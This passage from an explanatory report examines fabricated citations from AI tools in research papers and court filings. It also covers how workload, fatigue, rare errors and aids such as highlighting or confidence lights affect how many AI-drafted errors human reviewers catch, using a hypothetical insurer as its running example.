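GPTZero benefits commercially from a large count, but anyone can look up the citations, which limits how far it could exaggerate. The count also leaves out any fabrications its tool missed. Authors may have added some of the citations after acceptance, when reviewers no longer read the paper. That wouldn't explain the more than 50 fabrications GPTZero found in submissions still under review at another conference, ICLR 2026. Some of those papers had average ratings of 8 out of 10.

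### Larger counts from linguistics and medicine

Fabricated citations have also appeared in peer-reviewed conference papers. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) examined all 17,842 papers from the 2024 and 2025 meetings of ACL, NAACL and EMNLP, three conferences on language technology. Software extracted about 740,000 citations and flagged 2,950 papers with at least one title that it couldn't match to a database. A manual check of the flagged papers found fabricated citations in 295 of them, 20 from 2024 and 275 from 2025. At EMNLP 2025, the most recent of the meetings, 3.7% of papers contained fabricated citations.

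The true number is probably higher, because the software only checked citations that mentioned these conferences or arXiv, a repository of research papers. The researchers also counted a citation as fabricated only if they could find no such work, or if at least two key details matched no reliable source. About two-thirds of the affected papers had just one or two suspicious citations, in a field where the typical paper has 39. Sakai and colleagues warn against blaming the authors' use of AI for every case, since people copy faulty entries from Google Scholar and reference managers.

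Topaz and colleagues published a much larger count for medicine in *The Lancet* in May 2026, in a research letter titled *Fabricated citations*. The letter covers 2,471,758 open-access papers published between January 2023 and 18 February 2026, with 125,615,773 references, according to HealthDay's *Audit study reveals fabricated references used in number of medical papers* (2026). Software checked the 97.1 million references that had a PubMed identifier, the number that a widely used index of medical literature assigns to each article, and found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers.

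That works out at one reference in 24,000 and one paper in 880, but the rate rose steeply over the period. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) gives it as one paper in 2,828 for 2023 and one in 458 for 2025. By early 2026, in data that run to 18 February, it had reached one in 277. (The "12-fold" increase in news reports refers to the number of fabricated references per 10,000 papers. The share of papers affected rose about tenfold.)

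The software's precision was 91%. If that applies to the final count, about 360 of the 4,046 references are genuine. The audit probably missed more fabricated references than that, because it excluded the 23% of references that had no PubMed identifier. An invented article has no identifier of its own, so the audit could count it only if somebody had attached another article's number to it.

Counts of fabricated references vary greatly with the method used. *Testing Our Foundations* (Denny, Barbre and colleagues, 2027) summarises an estimate by Zhao and colleagues of 146,932 hallucinated references in 2025 alone, about 36 times as many as Topaz's team found in just over three years. Zhao's team compared the share of references that matched no known work before and after language models came into wide use, and attributed the increase to hallucination. Some of those references may be ordinary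 errors. Many also never passed a journal's reviewers, because the material included three large collections of preprints, which authors post without waiting for peer review. Denny and colleagues checked candidates by hand in their own field, computing education, and confirmed 17 fabricated references at its main 2026 conference, up from three the year before.

Publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the affected papers when Topaz and colleagues did their audit, according to Columbia Nursing's *Nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical papers have fake citations* (2026). One of the papers had 18 fabricated references among the 30 that the software checked.

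### Court decisions and the fall in 2026

Damien Charlotin, who teaches legal data analysis in Paris, tracks court decisions about AI-generated fabrications in *AI Hallucination Cases*, a database he started in April 2025. He generally includes a case only if a court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material. The database had 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). Most involve people representing themselves, who had no lawyer to check their work. More than 800 involve licensed lawyers, according to *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026).

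The quarterly counts fell over the first three quarters of 2026, from 462 to 435 to 376. The fourth quarter has 117 cases so far, which puts it on pace for about 200 by the end of December. Charlotin mainly credits better AI models and tools, and he told Robert that he doesn't think there are that many cases, "all things considered". He has developed a commercial-style reference checker himself, so playing the problem down doesn't obviously serve his interests. His explanation also fits with lawyers using AI more. Hicks cites a survey in which 96% of summer associates at law firms used it at work, up from 80% a year earlier. If use is rising while cases fall, the number of cases per AI-assisted filing must be falling even faster, provided that courts still notice and write about fabrications as often as before.

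However, the recent counts are likely to grow. The database had 1,455 cases on 17 May and gained another 879 by 23 November. The quarterly figures show only about 700 decisions made in that period, if they cover the whole database and the second quarter's cases were evenly spread. The other 175 or so would be decisions from before 17 May that Charlotin learned about later. Similar additions could shrink the drop between the first and third quarters, which is only 86 cases.

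### Real cases that don't support the point

Another possibility is that errors that are harder to spot are replacing invented cases. Calvert (2026) reports in *A Ceaseless Struggle* that in February 2026 the Fifth Circuit, a US federal appeals court, said the problem "now often manifests as false quotes" or false statements of law. In *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, Brinsa (2026) describes a Delaware lawyer who removed the quotation marks from fabricated quotations in a brief but left the false legal claims in place. Hicks cites tests in which even the strongest models sometimes relied on decisions that a court had since set aside, or conceded points the client didn't need to concede.

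These examples show that subtle errors exist, but not that they are replacing crude ones. Subtle errors aren't new, either. In September 2025 a Texas judge found that a lawyer had misstated the content of at least six cases in one motion, according to Bloomberg Law's *Texas Judge Hints at Sanctions Over Attorney's AI Mistakes* (2025). Even in *Mata v. Avianca*, the New York case that made the problem famous in 2023, Charlotin lists seven misrepresented precedents and ten fabricated ones.

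Charlotin records fabricated cases, false quotations and misrepresented cases separately, so a count of each by quarter would be better evidence. It would still understate any shift from fabricated to misrepresented cases, because a clerk can find out in a minute that a case doesn't exist but has to read a real case to learn that it doesn't support the argument. A fall in total cases could therefore partly reflect a shift to errors that courts are less likely to notice.

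### A prosecutor's imaginary precedent

Bot Mutiny's *CPS Prosecutor Relied on Nonexistent Case in Decision to Prosecute Child* (2026) describes an English High Court case from October 2026 in which a fabrication got past several people. Police had arrested a boy over an alleged offence when he was 11, and the Crown Prosecution Service (CPS), which prosecutes most criminal cases in England and Wales, decided to charge him. In February 2026 his solicitors asked the CPS to review that decision.

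On 21 April a senior prosecutor decided to continue the case and wrote up her reasons, referring three times to a Court of Appeal decision, *R v J*, that does not exist. She was the first person who should have looked it up. The CPS had two more chances to find the error: when the Chief Crown Prosecutor confirmed her decision six days later, and when the CPS emailed the record to the boy's lawyers on 7 October.

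His lawyers found no such case. The prosecutor said she had meant a different, real decision from 15 years earlier. Two judges called her explanation "unsatisfactory" but ruled that the error had not affected the outcome. The *Guardian* understood that the citation came from an AI answer generated during an internet search. The CPS said its rules already required a person to check AI results, according to *Прецедент, якого не існує* (2026), an account of the *Guardian* report by the Ukrainian legal outlet Закон і Бізнес.

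In an earlier CPS case, an extradition appeal, even more people had the chance to find the error. Legal Futures' *CPS admits putting hallucinated cases before High Court* describes how, in 2025, the CPS cited two nonexistent cases in its grounds for opposing the appeal. A junior barrister copied them into another document. The court had the citations before it when it decided whether the appeal could go ahead, and nobody noticed the error. The CPS's barristers then dropped both cases from their written argument in February 2026 without explaining why. Junior counsel had queried the citations internally shortly before the opposing side did.

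Opposing lawyers seem to be good at finding these errors, and they have a strong motive to look up every authority. In a New York foreclosure appeal described in NYSBA's *Beyond the Mirage*, the opposing lawyer found six invented cases in the opening brief, and the defendant's later papers brought the total to 23 fake citations. Journal readers and members who receive an insurer's letters rarely look up the sources, which is one reason a fabrication in an article or letter could go unnoticed for years.

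### The fabrications that reviewers caught

None of these counts gives a detection rate. The 53 NeurIPS papers are the ones that got past reviewers, and their number depends on how many papers with fabrications were submitted and how many of those the reviewers caught. If reviewers caught none, 53 were submitted. If they caught 90%, 530 were submitted, and reviewers had 477 of them corrected or rejected. The published papers would look the same in both cases. The insurer's log had the reverse problem, because it recorded only the faults that reviewers caught.

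Journals and reviewers do catch some fabrications. Bove (2026) reports in *AI hallucinations are infiltrating expert work* that Topaz began his audit after a journal questioned a reference that an AI tool had inserted into one of his own submissions while polishing the text. The journal raised it before publication, so it would not have appeared in a count like his. Denny and colleagues mention a reviewer for a large computing conference who came across many fabricated references.

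Court records can also miss fabrications that a judge doesn't notice or doesn't mention, and they can't show which groups check best. In Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026), people representing themselves account for 64% of the entries and lawyers for 18%. Lee, a barrister, points out that this doesn't establish how often either group makes mistakes. Calculating those rates would require knowing how many filings each group had prepared with AI.

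Researchers could use the reviews ICLR publishes, which include those of rejected papers, to estimate how often peer reviewers catch fabricated citations. They would take every submission with a fabricated citation and count how many of its reviewers mentioned the problem.

### Whether anybody was asked to check

One NeurIPS paper cited a work by "Firstname Lastname and Others", with a note that the web address was still "to be updated". Spotting this takes no expertise or searching, so probably neither the reviewers nor the authors read the entry. Ansari concludes that checking citations isn't part of a reviewer's standard work. Topaz and colleagues conclude the same about medical journals, citing systematic reviews that found errors in roughly a quarter of references.

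This is understandable given the work involved. If looking up a reference takes two minutes and a paper has 39 references, the typical number at the language conferences, each reviewer would need 78 minutes to check them. With three reviewers for each of the 21,575 papers submitted to NeurIPS in 2025, that comes to about 84,000 hours, most of it spent repeating another reviewer's lookups. Assigning one person per paper would cut this to about 28,000 hours, and software could do much of the work.

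Reviewers can therefore review every paper but check almost none of the citations, in which case their skill at recognising a fake citation hardly matters. Some reviewers may have clicked a link and been fooled by the genuine paper it led to, but the placeholder entries suggest that many never clicked.

Lawyers have less of an excuse, because checking authorities is their job. The Texas judge told the lawyer that she was basing her sanctions on his signature "as a sworn officer of the court". In the extradition case, the CPS accepted that the "operative cause" was a human failure to verify the citations. These lawyers skipped the check or did it in a way that couldn't work. When the other side challenged the invented cases in *Mata*, the lawyers submitted what they presented as copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also written.

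An experiment like Biro's, in which physicians had the faulty drafts in front of them, is therefore a poor guide to these failures, though a better one to misdescribed cases, which a reviewer can misjudge even with the source open. To catch invented sources, an organisation first has to make sure that somebody looks them up. If an insurer's letter cites clause 14.2 of a member's plan, an instruction to "review the letter" leaves it unclear whether anyone has to look up the clause. The insurer could instead require a named reviewer to open the plan at that clause and record having done so.

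## How workload and rare errors change what reviewers catch

Looking up every clause that a letter cites makes the review longer, and an insurer has limited reviewer time each month. To stay within Naito's limit, the invented insurer needs 833 hours a month to spend five minutes on every letter. If it has five reviewers who each work 20 eight-hour days a month, it has only 800 hours.

The team is 33 hours short each month. Reviewers can leave 400 letters unread, or spend 12 seconds less on every letter. They can also keep spending five minutes on each letter and let a backlog build up, which would reach 400 letters after a month and 4,800 after a year. Managers can see unread and late letters, but nobody records the 12 seconds cut from each review, so reviewers will probably start by reading faster.

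Hiring more reviewers helps only for a while if the load grows by a fixed percentage each year. At 30% a year, the load doubles in 2.6 years, according to Naito, which cancels the benefit of doubling the staff. He is mainly concerned with institutions that anyone can send work to, such as Japan's patent office, which received 82,188 applications in December 2025, about 2.7 times as many as in the month before.

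### Delays that start before the hours run out

A team with enough hours can still fall far behind, because work doesn't arrive evenly. Take one reviewer who can handle 12 letters an hour on average, and suppose that both the arrivals and the reading times vary randomly. In the simplest textbook model of a queue, the average time between a letter's arrival and the end of its review is

Hours per letter = 1 / (12 − arrivals per hour)

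| Arrivals per hour | Share of time the reviewer is busy | Average time per letter, including waiting | Average number of letters waiting or being read |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 50% | 10 minutes | 1 |
| 10 | 83% | 30 minutes | 5 |
| 11 | 92% | 1 hour | 11 |
| 11.5 | 96% | 2 hours | 23 |

Going from 10 letters an hour to 11.5 adds 15% to the work and quadruples the delay. At 12 an hour, the queue keeps getting longer. The reviewer still has some idle minutes at 11.5, but they come when no letters are waiting and can't be saved for the next burst. Sharing a queue helps because one reviewer can take letters while another is stuck on a long one. If two such reviewers shared 20 letters an hour, the average letter would be finished about 16 minutes after it arrived, instead of 30.

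Uneven reading times also lengthen the queue. At 10 arrivals an hour, a letter waits 25 minutes before anyone opens it. If every letter took exactly five minutes to read, the wait would be half as long.

Most AI drafts need only a quick check, but a few cause a lot of trouble later. *Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) models a team that reviews AI drafts and also has to repair the errors it misses. In the paper's example, a task takes an hour by hand. With AI it takes 51 minutes on average, with a half-hour review every time and a long repair in 15% of cases. But the long repairs delay the tasks queued behind them. By the paper's formula, when 0.6 tasks arrive an hour, a task waits about 50 minutes if the team works by hand and about 60 minutes if it uses AI. Above 0.76 tasks an hour, the wait is shorter with AI, because a team working by hand is then so close to its limit that the minutes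 saved per task matter more than the uneven workload.

### Why a busy reviewer checks less

In the same model, a reviewer glances at each draft, estimates the chance that it contains an error, and decides how long to spend on it. Call that chance π and the loss from an escaped error K. Each unit of checking time removes a fraction of the remaining risk, at a rate κ that measures the reviewer's skill. The first moments of checking therefore reduce the expected loss at a rate of κ × K × π. They also hold up every other task in the queue, at a cost of θ per unit of time. Checking is worth starting only if the benefit exceeds the cost, which gives a review threshold of

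π* = θ / (κ × K)

Reviewers don't check drafts whose estimated risk is below the threshold π*. When the queue gets longer, θ and π* both rise, and reviewers spend less time on the drafts they still check.

Bartolucci and Vivo compare two workloads that differ only in how many drafts are risky. With more risky drafts, the team has more to check and repair, and the chance of error above which it checks a draft rises from 10.6% to 32.9%. The team would check a draft with a 25% chance of being wrong only in the workload with fewer risky drafts.

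The reviewers in this model minimise the total harm from errors and delays, so they aren't lazy or biased. But Bartolucci and Vivo derive the result from assumptions and have no data on real reviewers. Real reviewers may check even less than the model predicts. The model assumes that reviewers give the errors they miss full weight, but an insurer's reviewers hear about the backlog every morning and may never hear about the member who missed an appeal deadline.

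### Attention over a long session

Tired reviewers might also miss more even when they take the full five minutes. Psychologists have studied this since the 1940s, when Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer move around a dial for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They missed more of the jumps after the first half hour. This decline is usually called the vigilance decrement. *Retrospective Review of the Drop in Observer Detection Performance Over Time* (Taylor-Phillips, Elze and colleagues, 2014) defines it broadly enough to include people becoming less likely to report a target, whether or not one is there.

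Findings from skilled work are less consistent. *Fatigue and performance in interpreting breast screening mammograms* (Taylor-Phillips, Clarke and colleagues, 2012) used four years of records from an English screening centre, where seven readers had examined over 170,000 cases. The readers recalled 2.3% more women for further tests in the first ten cases after a break than in the next ten. They may have found more cancers when fresh, or they may have raised more false alarms.

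*Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a workshop with 197 radiologists in which the false alarm rate rose from about 17% in the early morning to 28% in the late morning. This decline in performance runs opposite to the vigilance decrement, in which reviewers raise fewer alarms as time passes. Mou and colleagues also found nine people in an image-labelling project whose accuracy fell by more than ten percentage points between the first and second halves of their sessions. Because they were looking for people who got worse, this finding doesn't show how common such declines are.

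In the largest study, *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2024), 360 experts read the mammograms of more than a million women. As a session went on, the experts got faster and raised fewer false alarms, and the share of cancers they found did not change significantly.

One likely reason for the difference from Mackworth's result is that his observers could see the pointer jump only as it happened. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that a screening image stays in view until the reader moves on. The same is true of a letter. An insurer shouldn't assume that its reviewers catch few errors by late afternoon. It can check by comparing how many planted errors they catch at different times of day.

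### Rare targets

There is much better evidence that people miss more targets when the targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people look for tools in cluttered pictures that imitated luggage X-rays. Participants missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one and 30% when only 1% did, as *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports.

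Experts doing their ordinary jobs also miss more when what they are looking for is rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening work over nine months, slowly enough that cancer remained rare. Six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a single session, where half the cases had cancer. Radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in daily work and 12% in the session. The images were identical, but the session differed in other ways too. For example, the radiologists knew they were in a study.

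People miss more targets when targets are rare, partly because they spend less time searching each picture before moving on. They also demand more evidence before they report a target. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found that participants became much less willing to report a target when targets were rare. Their ability to tell targets from other things did not measurably change, and professionals' willingness dropped about as much as novices'. The average drop may be exaggerated, because smaller studies found larger drops, which can happen when journals don't publish weak results.

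The insurer's reviewers catch 70% of faulty letters and wrongly mark 5% of sound ones. If they became more reluctant to mark letters, and wrongly marked only 1% of sound ones, they would catch only 44% of faulty ones, even though their underlying ability hadn't changed. This estimate comes from the standard model of such decisions, which assumes that reviewers' suspicion follows a bell curve for each kind of letter.

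| | Faulty letters missed | Sound letters wrongly marked | Total mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original reviewers | 60 | 490 | 550 |
| More reluctant reviewers | 112 | 98 | 210 |

The reluctant reviewers make far fewer mistakes overall, so a manager who ranks staff by accuracy would reward them. But they also let almost twice as many faulty letters through, which leaves the insurer worse off if a miss does much more harm than a false alarm.

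### Remedies that failed and one that helped

Researchers have tried many ways to remove the low-prevalence effect, and most haven't worked. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists several that failed, including making people wait before answering, filming them while they search, and using an eye tracker to show them which parts of the picture they haven't looked at. Having two people search gave mixed results.

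One method eliminated the effect by making participants pick the item in each picture that most resembled the target, even if the target was absent. But this produces a false alarm on every picture without a target, and when researchers added a second step in which participants decided whether the chosen item was really a target, the effect came back. An insurer that asked reviewers to name the most doubtful sentence in each letter could have the same problem when the reviewers decided whether to act on that sentence.

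Making targets less rare works better. Becker and colleagues had students look for a letter T among Ls in 250 displays, 10% of which contained a T. When the researchers mixed in 50 extra displays that all contained a T, and told students after each one where it was, students found more of the Ts in the ordinary displays, with hardly any more false alarms. Further experiments suggested that the extra displays helped because they made Ts seem more common, and that they helped mostly with targets resembling the ones added.

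For the insurer, this would mean planting faulty letters. To raise the share of faulty letters from 2% to 10%, it would have to plant about 890 a month, which would take reviewers 74 hours to read and cost about $4,400. If the planted letters all had wrong deductibles, reviewers might get no better at noticing invented phone calls.

A second reader can make review worse if the organisation combines the two readers' answers badly. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) analysed an experiment in which students sorted images of blood cells into cancerous and healthy. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, the average student missed 51.1% of them. Taking the majority verdict of seven students increased the share missed, because when most students miss a cell, the majority verdict misses it too. An insurer with two readers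 should therefore hold a letter back if either reader marks it, although this also adds false alarms.

### Whether the effect carries over to letters

These experiments used pictures, whereas a reviewer of letters has to check a deductible against the plan document, because a wrong one looks just like a right one. The closest task that Caruso and colleagues discuss is face matching, where people decide whether two photographs show the same person. In that task, the low-prevalence effect appeared only when participants learned after each answer whether they had been right.

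Without such feedback, the opposite can happen. In experiments by Levari and colleagues, people who sorted items into categories broadened a category as its members became rarer. In one experiment that used written research proposals, participants rejected more of the ambiguous proposals as clearly unethical ones became less common. An insurer's reviewers rarely find out whether they were right, so they might become stricter as the drafts improve.

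However, the blood-cell experiment suggests that this won't protect them. The students got no feedback during the main task and still missed half of the rare cells. The researchers had told them how rare the cells were. An insurer's reviewers learn that errors are rare from months of reading correct letters, and many will have heard how accurate the new model is.

AHRQ's warning about highly reliable systems is an expectation, not a measured result. The experiments with AI drafts described earlier didn't test it, because none of them varied how often the drafts were wrong. In a simple direct test, some physicians would review the four faulty replies from Biro's experiment among 18 drafts, as before, and others would review the same four among 200. Such tests are hard to find, perhaps because they would take a lot of physicians' time.

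### Better drafts, weaker checking

If the effect carries over, reviewers will catch a smaller share of the errors that a more accurate AI system makes. This doesn't usually make the system more dangerous, because it makes fewer errors to begin with. At the miss rates in Wolfe's experiment, people looking at 1,000 pictures would miss 35 of 500 tools when half the pictures had one, and three of 10 when 1% did.

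Suppose a new model cuts the insurer's error rate from 2% to 0.2%, and the detection rate falls from 70% to 44% as a result. Of 20 faulty letters, reviewers now catch nine and miss 11. That is more than the six they would have missed at the old detection rate, but fewer than the 60 they missed with the old model. If the new model had only halved the error rate and the detection rate had fallen below 40%, more faulty letters would go out than before.

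Reading every letter still costs $50,000 a month, but with the new model each fault caught costs about $5,700 instead of $357. The insurer may also overestimate how many faults reviewers will catch if it relies on a 70% detection rate measured with the old model when it lets the new one write riskier letters.

### When reading more lets more errors through

Sending more letters to reviewers can increase the number of escaped errors, but only if reviewers get worse as they read more and the insurer can pick out the riskier letters. Suppose the insurer's five reviewers read the riskiest letters each month, and a reviewer's detection rate is 90% minus 0.4 percentage points for every letter read per day. Each letter still gets the same reading time, so detection falls only because reviewers get more tired.

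| Letters per reviewer per day | Share of all faulty letters that reviewers see | Detection rate | Faulty letters sent out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 50% | 80% | 120 |
| 50 | 80% | 70% | 88 |
| 75 | 95% | 60% | 86 |
| 100 | 100% | 50% | 100 |

Reviewing 100 letters a day instead of 75 means that reviewers also see the remaining ten faulty letters, 5% of all faulty letters. But it lowers the detection rate for the other 190, so the insurer sends out 14 more faulty letters than before.

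The result depends heavily on how the insurer picks letters and when reviewers read the risky ones. If the insurer picked letters at random, the same fatigue curve would give 160, 130, 110 and 100 faulty letters sent out, so reading more would help all the way to 100 a day. If fatigue builds up during the day and disappears overnight, reviewers can read the riskiest letters first, and reading extra letters in the afternoon won't reduce what they catch in the morning.

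*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) found the same pattern in a simulation. The simulated reviewer let more dangerous actions through when every action went to review than when about two-thirds did, but the simulation assumed that reviewers tire rather than measuring fatigue in people. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) uses a more elaborate curve, in which people improve during a warm-up, then decline, and recover fully by the next day. In its simulations, dividing the cases between people and AI was more accurate than giving all of them to either. Nobody has fitted such a curve to people reviewing AI-written letters, so the insurer can't look up where its turning point is, or whether it has one.

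### Limiting the work per reviewer

Some institutions limit workload without knowing exactly how it affects what reviewers catch. In the United States, federal rules forbid anyone who screens cell samples for cancer, such as cervical smears, from examining more than 100 slides in 24 hours. Laboratories may not use this maximum as a target, and supervisors must reassess each person's own limit at least every six months. *Standard; Cytotechnologist responsibilities* (2010), in the Code of Federal Regulations, also requires screeners to record their hours and the slides they read for any other employer, so that they don't exceed the limit by taking a second job. New York State's public health laboratory, the Wadsworth Center (2026), lists a lower limit of 80 gynaecological slides in proposed revisions to its standards.

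The legal maximum in a cytology laboratory, 100 slides in an eight-hour day, leaves 4.8 minutes for each slide. To read all 10,000 letters, the insurer's five reviewers would have to work at the same pace on a normal day.

If the insurer limited its reviewers to 60 letters a day, they would read 6,000 a month and leave 4,000. Managers would then have to hire more people, accept delays or release letters unread. All three are unwelcome, but managers would make that choice themselves instead of leaving it to tired reviewers who skim.

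The federal rules also require laboratories to re-examine at least 10% of the gynaecological cases that a screener judged negative, and to finish before they report those results. The selection must include random cases and, where possible, patients at higher risk, and screeners shouldn't know in advance which slides it will include. If the insurer rechecked a random 10% of the 9,370 letters its reviewers pass, it would reread 937 letters containing about six of the 60 missed faults. At a detection rate of 70%, it would catch about four of them, for about $4,700. It would catch more by choosing riskier letters, but even a random selection would give it some idea of how much its reviewers miss.

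### Limiting what comes in

STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has tried to limit how many papers reach its reviewers. It received about 800 submissions in each of the previous two years. *Explaining the New Policies*, which sets out the rules for 2027, says AI has made it much easier to produce papers on important problems without understanding them. The committee feared it would get too many submissions to discuss properly.

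Each author may now appear on at most five submissions. Authors have to give their names, agree to public posting of their papers, and record a video explaining the work. According to STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, the video should last 20 to 30 minutes, and a paper without one counts as withdrawn. Reviewers don't have to watch the videos, and watching all of them once would take at least 555 hours. The requirement works mainly by making it harder to submit, especially for people who can't explain their own paper.

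The committee had expected 1,200 to 1,600 submissions, or perhaps many more without new rules. STOC's public list has 1,665, which is about 17 papers for each of the committee's 99 members, up from eight. The rules may still have reduced the number of submissions, since nobody knows how many would have arrived without them.

A limit of five papers affects only people who would otherwise have submitted more than five, so it does very little to slow growth if most of that growth comes from new authors with one or two papers each. For 2027, ICLR, the AI conference mentioned earlier, limits each author to 20 papers, but it also has a one-paper limit for people who have never published at a major conference in the field. An insurer has a more direct option than either conference. It decides which letters the AI drafts, so it can exclude the kinds that its reviewers don't have time to check.

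## Tools and prompts that help reviewers find errors

The insurer can also try to help reviewers find more errors in the five minutes they spend on each letter. Software can highlight the sentences most likely to be wrong, or open the plan document at the clause that a letter cites. It can also do some checks itself, such as comparing every deductible with the member database.

Highlighting some sentences can distract a reviewer from errors in the others, and evidence takes time to read. When software replaces the reader, any error it can't detect goes out in the letter. To judge an aid, the insurer would need to know how it affects the detection rate, the false alarm rate and the time per letter. Few studies measure all three.

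### Highlighting doubtful sentences

In *The Performance-Perception Gap in Hallucination-Risk Visualization*, Kamei, Sakata and colleagues (2026) had 12 people answer multiple-choice questions about fictional company documents. They worked from AI-written texts, some of which contained an inserted contradiction, an unsupported claim or both. They could open the source documents and had five minutes for each text and its three questions. Each person read 20 texts with each of four displays, for a total of 960 trials.

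| Display | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| No highlights | 78.1% |
| Doubtful sentences in one colour | 84.4% |
| One colour for contradictions, another for unsupported claims | 87.5% |
| Two colours plus short explanations | 86.9% |

All three kinds of highlighting clearly beat no highlighting, but the differences among them could be chance. Participants still ranked the displays that showed more as more useful, and ranked the one with explanations highest. They opened the source documents about 12 times per 20 texts with two colours and 9 times when explanations were added. The evidence for that drop is weak, but some people may have read the explanation instead of the source. If the insurer chose the display its reviewers liked best, they might check less.

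In trials finished within the time limit, participants also took about 11% longer with two colours than with one. That would add about 92 hours a month to the insurer's 833, for an improvement that may not be real.

Kamei and colleagues measured whether people came away with the right facts, which differs from a detection rate and doesn't measure false alarms. Their detector, OpenAI's GPT-5, was also unusually good. It wrote the texts and chose which sentences to highlight, and it highlighted all 104 faulty sentences and only 19 of the 501 sound ones. The main experiment therefore couldn't show what happens when a faulty sentence isn't highlighted.

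If each sound sentence had the same 3.8% chance of a false highlight, independently of the others, 54% of sound 20-sentence letters would contain at least one, or about 5,300 of the insurer's 9,800 sound letters. Reviewers would stop far too many letters if they trusted the highlights, and would lose the benefit if they learned to ignore them. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, cite an experiment in which highlighting uncertain passages made people accept fewer wrong answers but also reject more correct ones.

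To see what wrong highlights do, Kamei and colleagues gave the same 12 people another 20 texts in the two-colour display and reversed the detector's labels on ten of them. Participants answered 78.6% of the questions correctly on those ten, against 90.0% on the ten with unaltered labels. They didn't clearly take longer or open the documents more often when the labels were reversed, so they may not have noticed. But the two sets of ten contained different texts, one of which may simply have been harder, and everyone did this part last. (The 78.6% is almost the same as the score without highlights. Perhaps reversed labels only cancel the benefit of highlighting, but that comparison also uses different texts.)

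A prioritized list of passages to check may save reviewers more time than marks scattered over the page. *U-Lens* (Mei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared such a list with ordinary confidence cues in a study of 18 participants, who could do only a limited amount of checking on long AI answers. Participants checked more efficiently with the list and reported a lower workload.

### Errors that get a green light

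Reviewers can be shown a traffic-light rating for a whole output instead of for single sentences. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians worked through six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-5.1's advice, which contained deliberate errors in three cases. A randomly chosen group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests and an accuracy rating for each case, marked with a red, orange or green light. That group scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

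The score averages cases with sound advice and cases with flawed advice, so it isn't a detection rate. If the whole gain came from the three flawed cases, scores on those cases would have risen by about 15 points. The same physicians saw both the general accuracy figure and the lights, so the trial can't show which of them helped.

According to the registered plan for *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, the color of the lights depended on the average confidence of GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-5.1 was therefore rating its own advice. The light was red if average confidence was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was higher but below 100%, and green only at 100%. Few errors should get a green light under such a strict rule, but any that do must have 100% confidence from all three models, perhaps because all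 three learned from the same outdated guideline, so adding a fourth model might not help much.

The overall gain doesn't show how physicians treated an error under a green light, and there is reason to worry. In the mammogram experiment that Sánchez describes, even very experienced radiologists' correct ratings fell from 82.3% to 45.5% when the suggestion they saw was wrong. One of the eight chatbot users whom Warren and colleagues interviewed took high confidence to mean that the system had already "double-checked" the answer, so she wouldn't need to. Others read a percentage as the chance that the answer was right, or as the share of the answer that was right, and some switched between meanings in the same interview.

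Suppose that a traffic light raises the insurer's detection rate from 70% to 90% on letters marked red or orange, and lowers it to 40% on letters marked green. (These rates are assumptions, though the drop is about as steep as the one among those radiologists.) If 80% of the 200 faulty letters get a red or orange light, reviewers catch 144 of those and 16 of the green ones, so 40 faulty letters go out instead of 60. If only half of the faulty letters get a red or orange light, 70 go out, which is worse than having no light. The light reduces the number of faulty letters sent only if it marks more than 60% of them red or orange.

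Even where the light helps, 24 of the 40 faulty letters that go out are green. The insurer would struggle to notice this, because reviewers would seem to do very well on the letters everyone is worried about.

### Telling reviewers what to look for

A checklist tells reviewers which errors to look for without marking any output as safe. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026), experts assessed AI answers to scholarly questions. Invented citation details were pervasive in the first round, but the experts rarely caught them. One expert did so by chance, after seeing mistakes in their own name. In a later round, the experts had a list of error types, and types of hallucination were among the errors they identified most often. Other differences between the rounds may have contributed, and the results don't show how many correct passages the list led the experts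 to reject.

Reviewers can also read what someone else has found. *Beyond Majority Vote* (2026) describes medical professionals who judged sections of chatbot answers and then saw comments about possible errors. After reading the comments, they changed their verdict from "no error" to "error" in 8% of sections, but rated most of those errors as minor. This is a modest gain for the effort of a second reading, but software could reduce that effort by supplying the comments.

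### Showing the evidence and withholding the verdict

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind found that showing reviewers a software fact-checker's verdict on a sentence can be a mistake. They asked online workers whether AI-written sentences were accurate. An AI fact-checker had researched each sentence, and different groups of workers saw different parts of its work. The comparison covers the 280 sentences on which the fact-checker was least confident.

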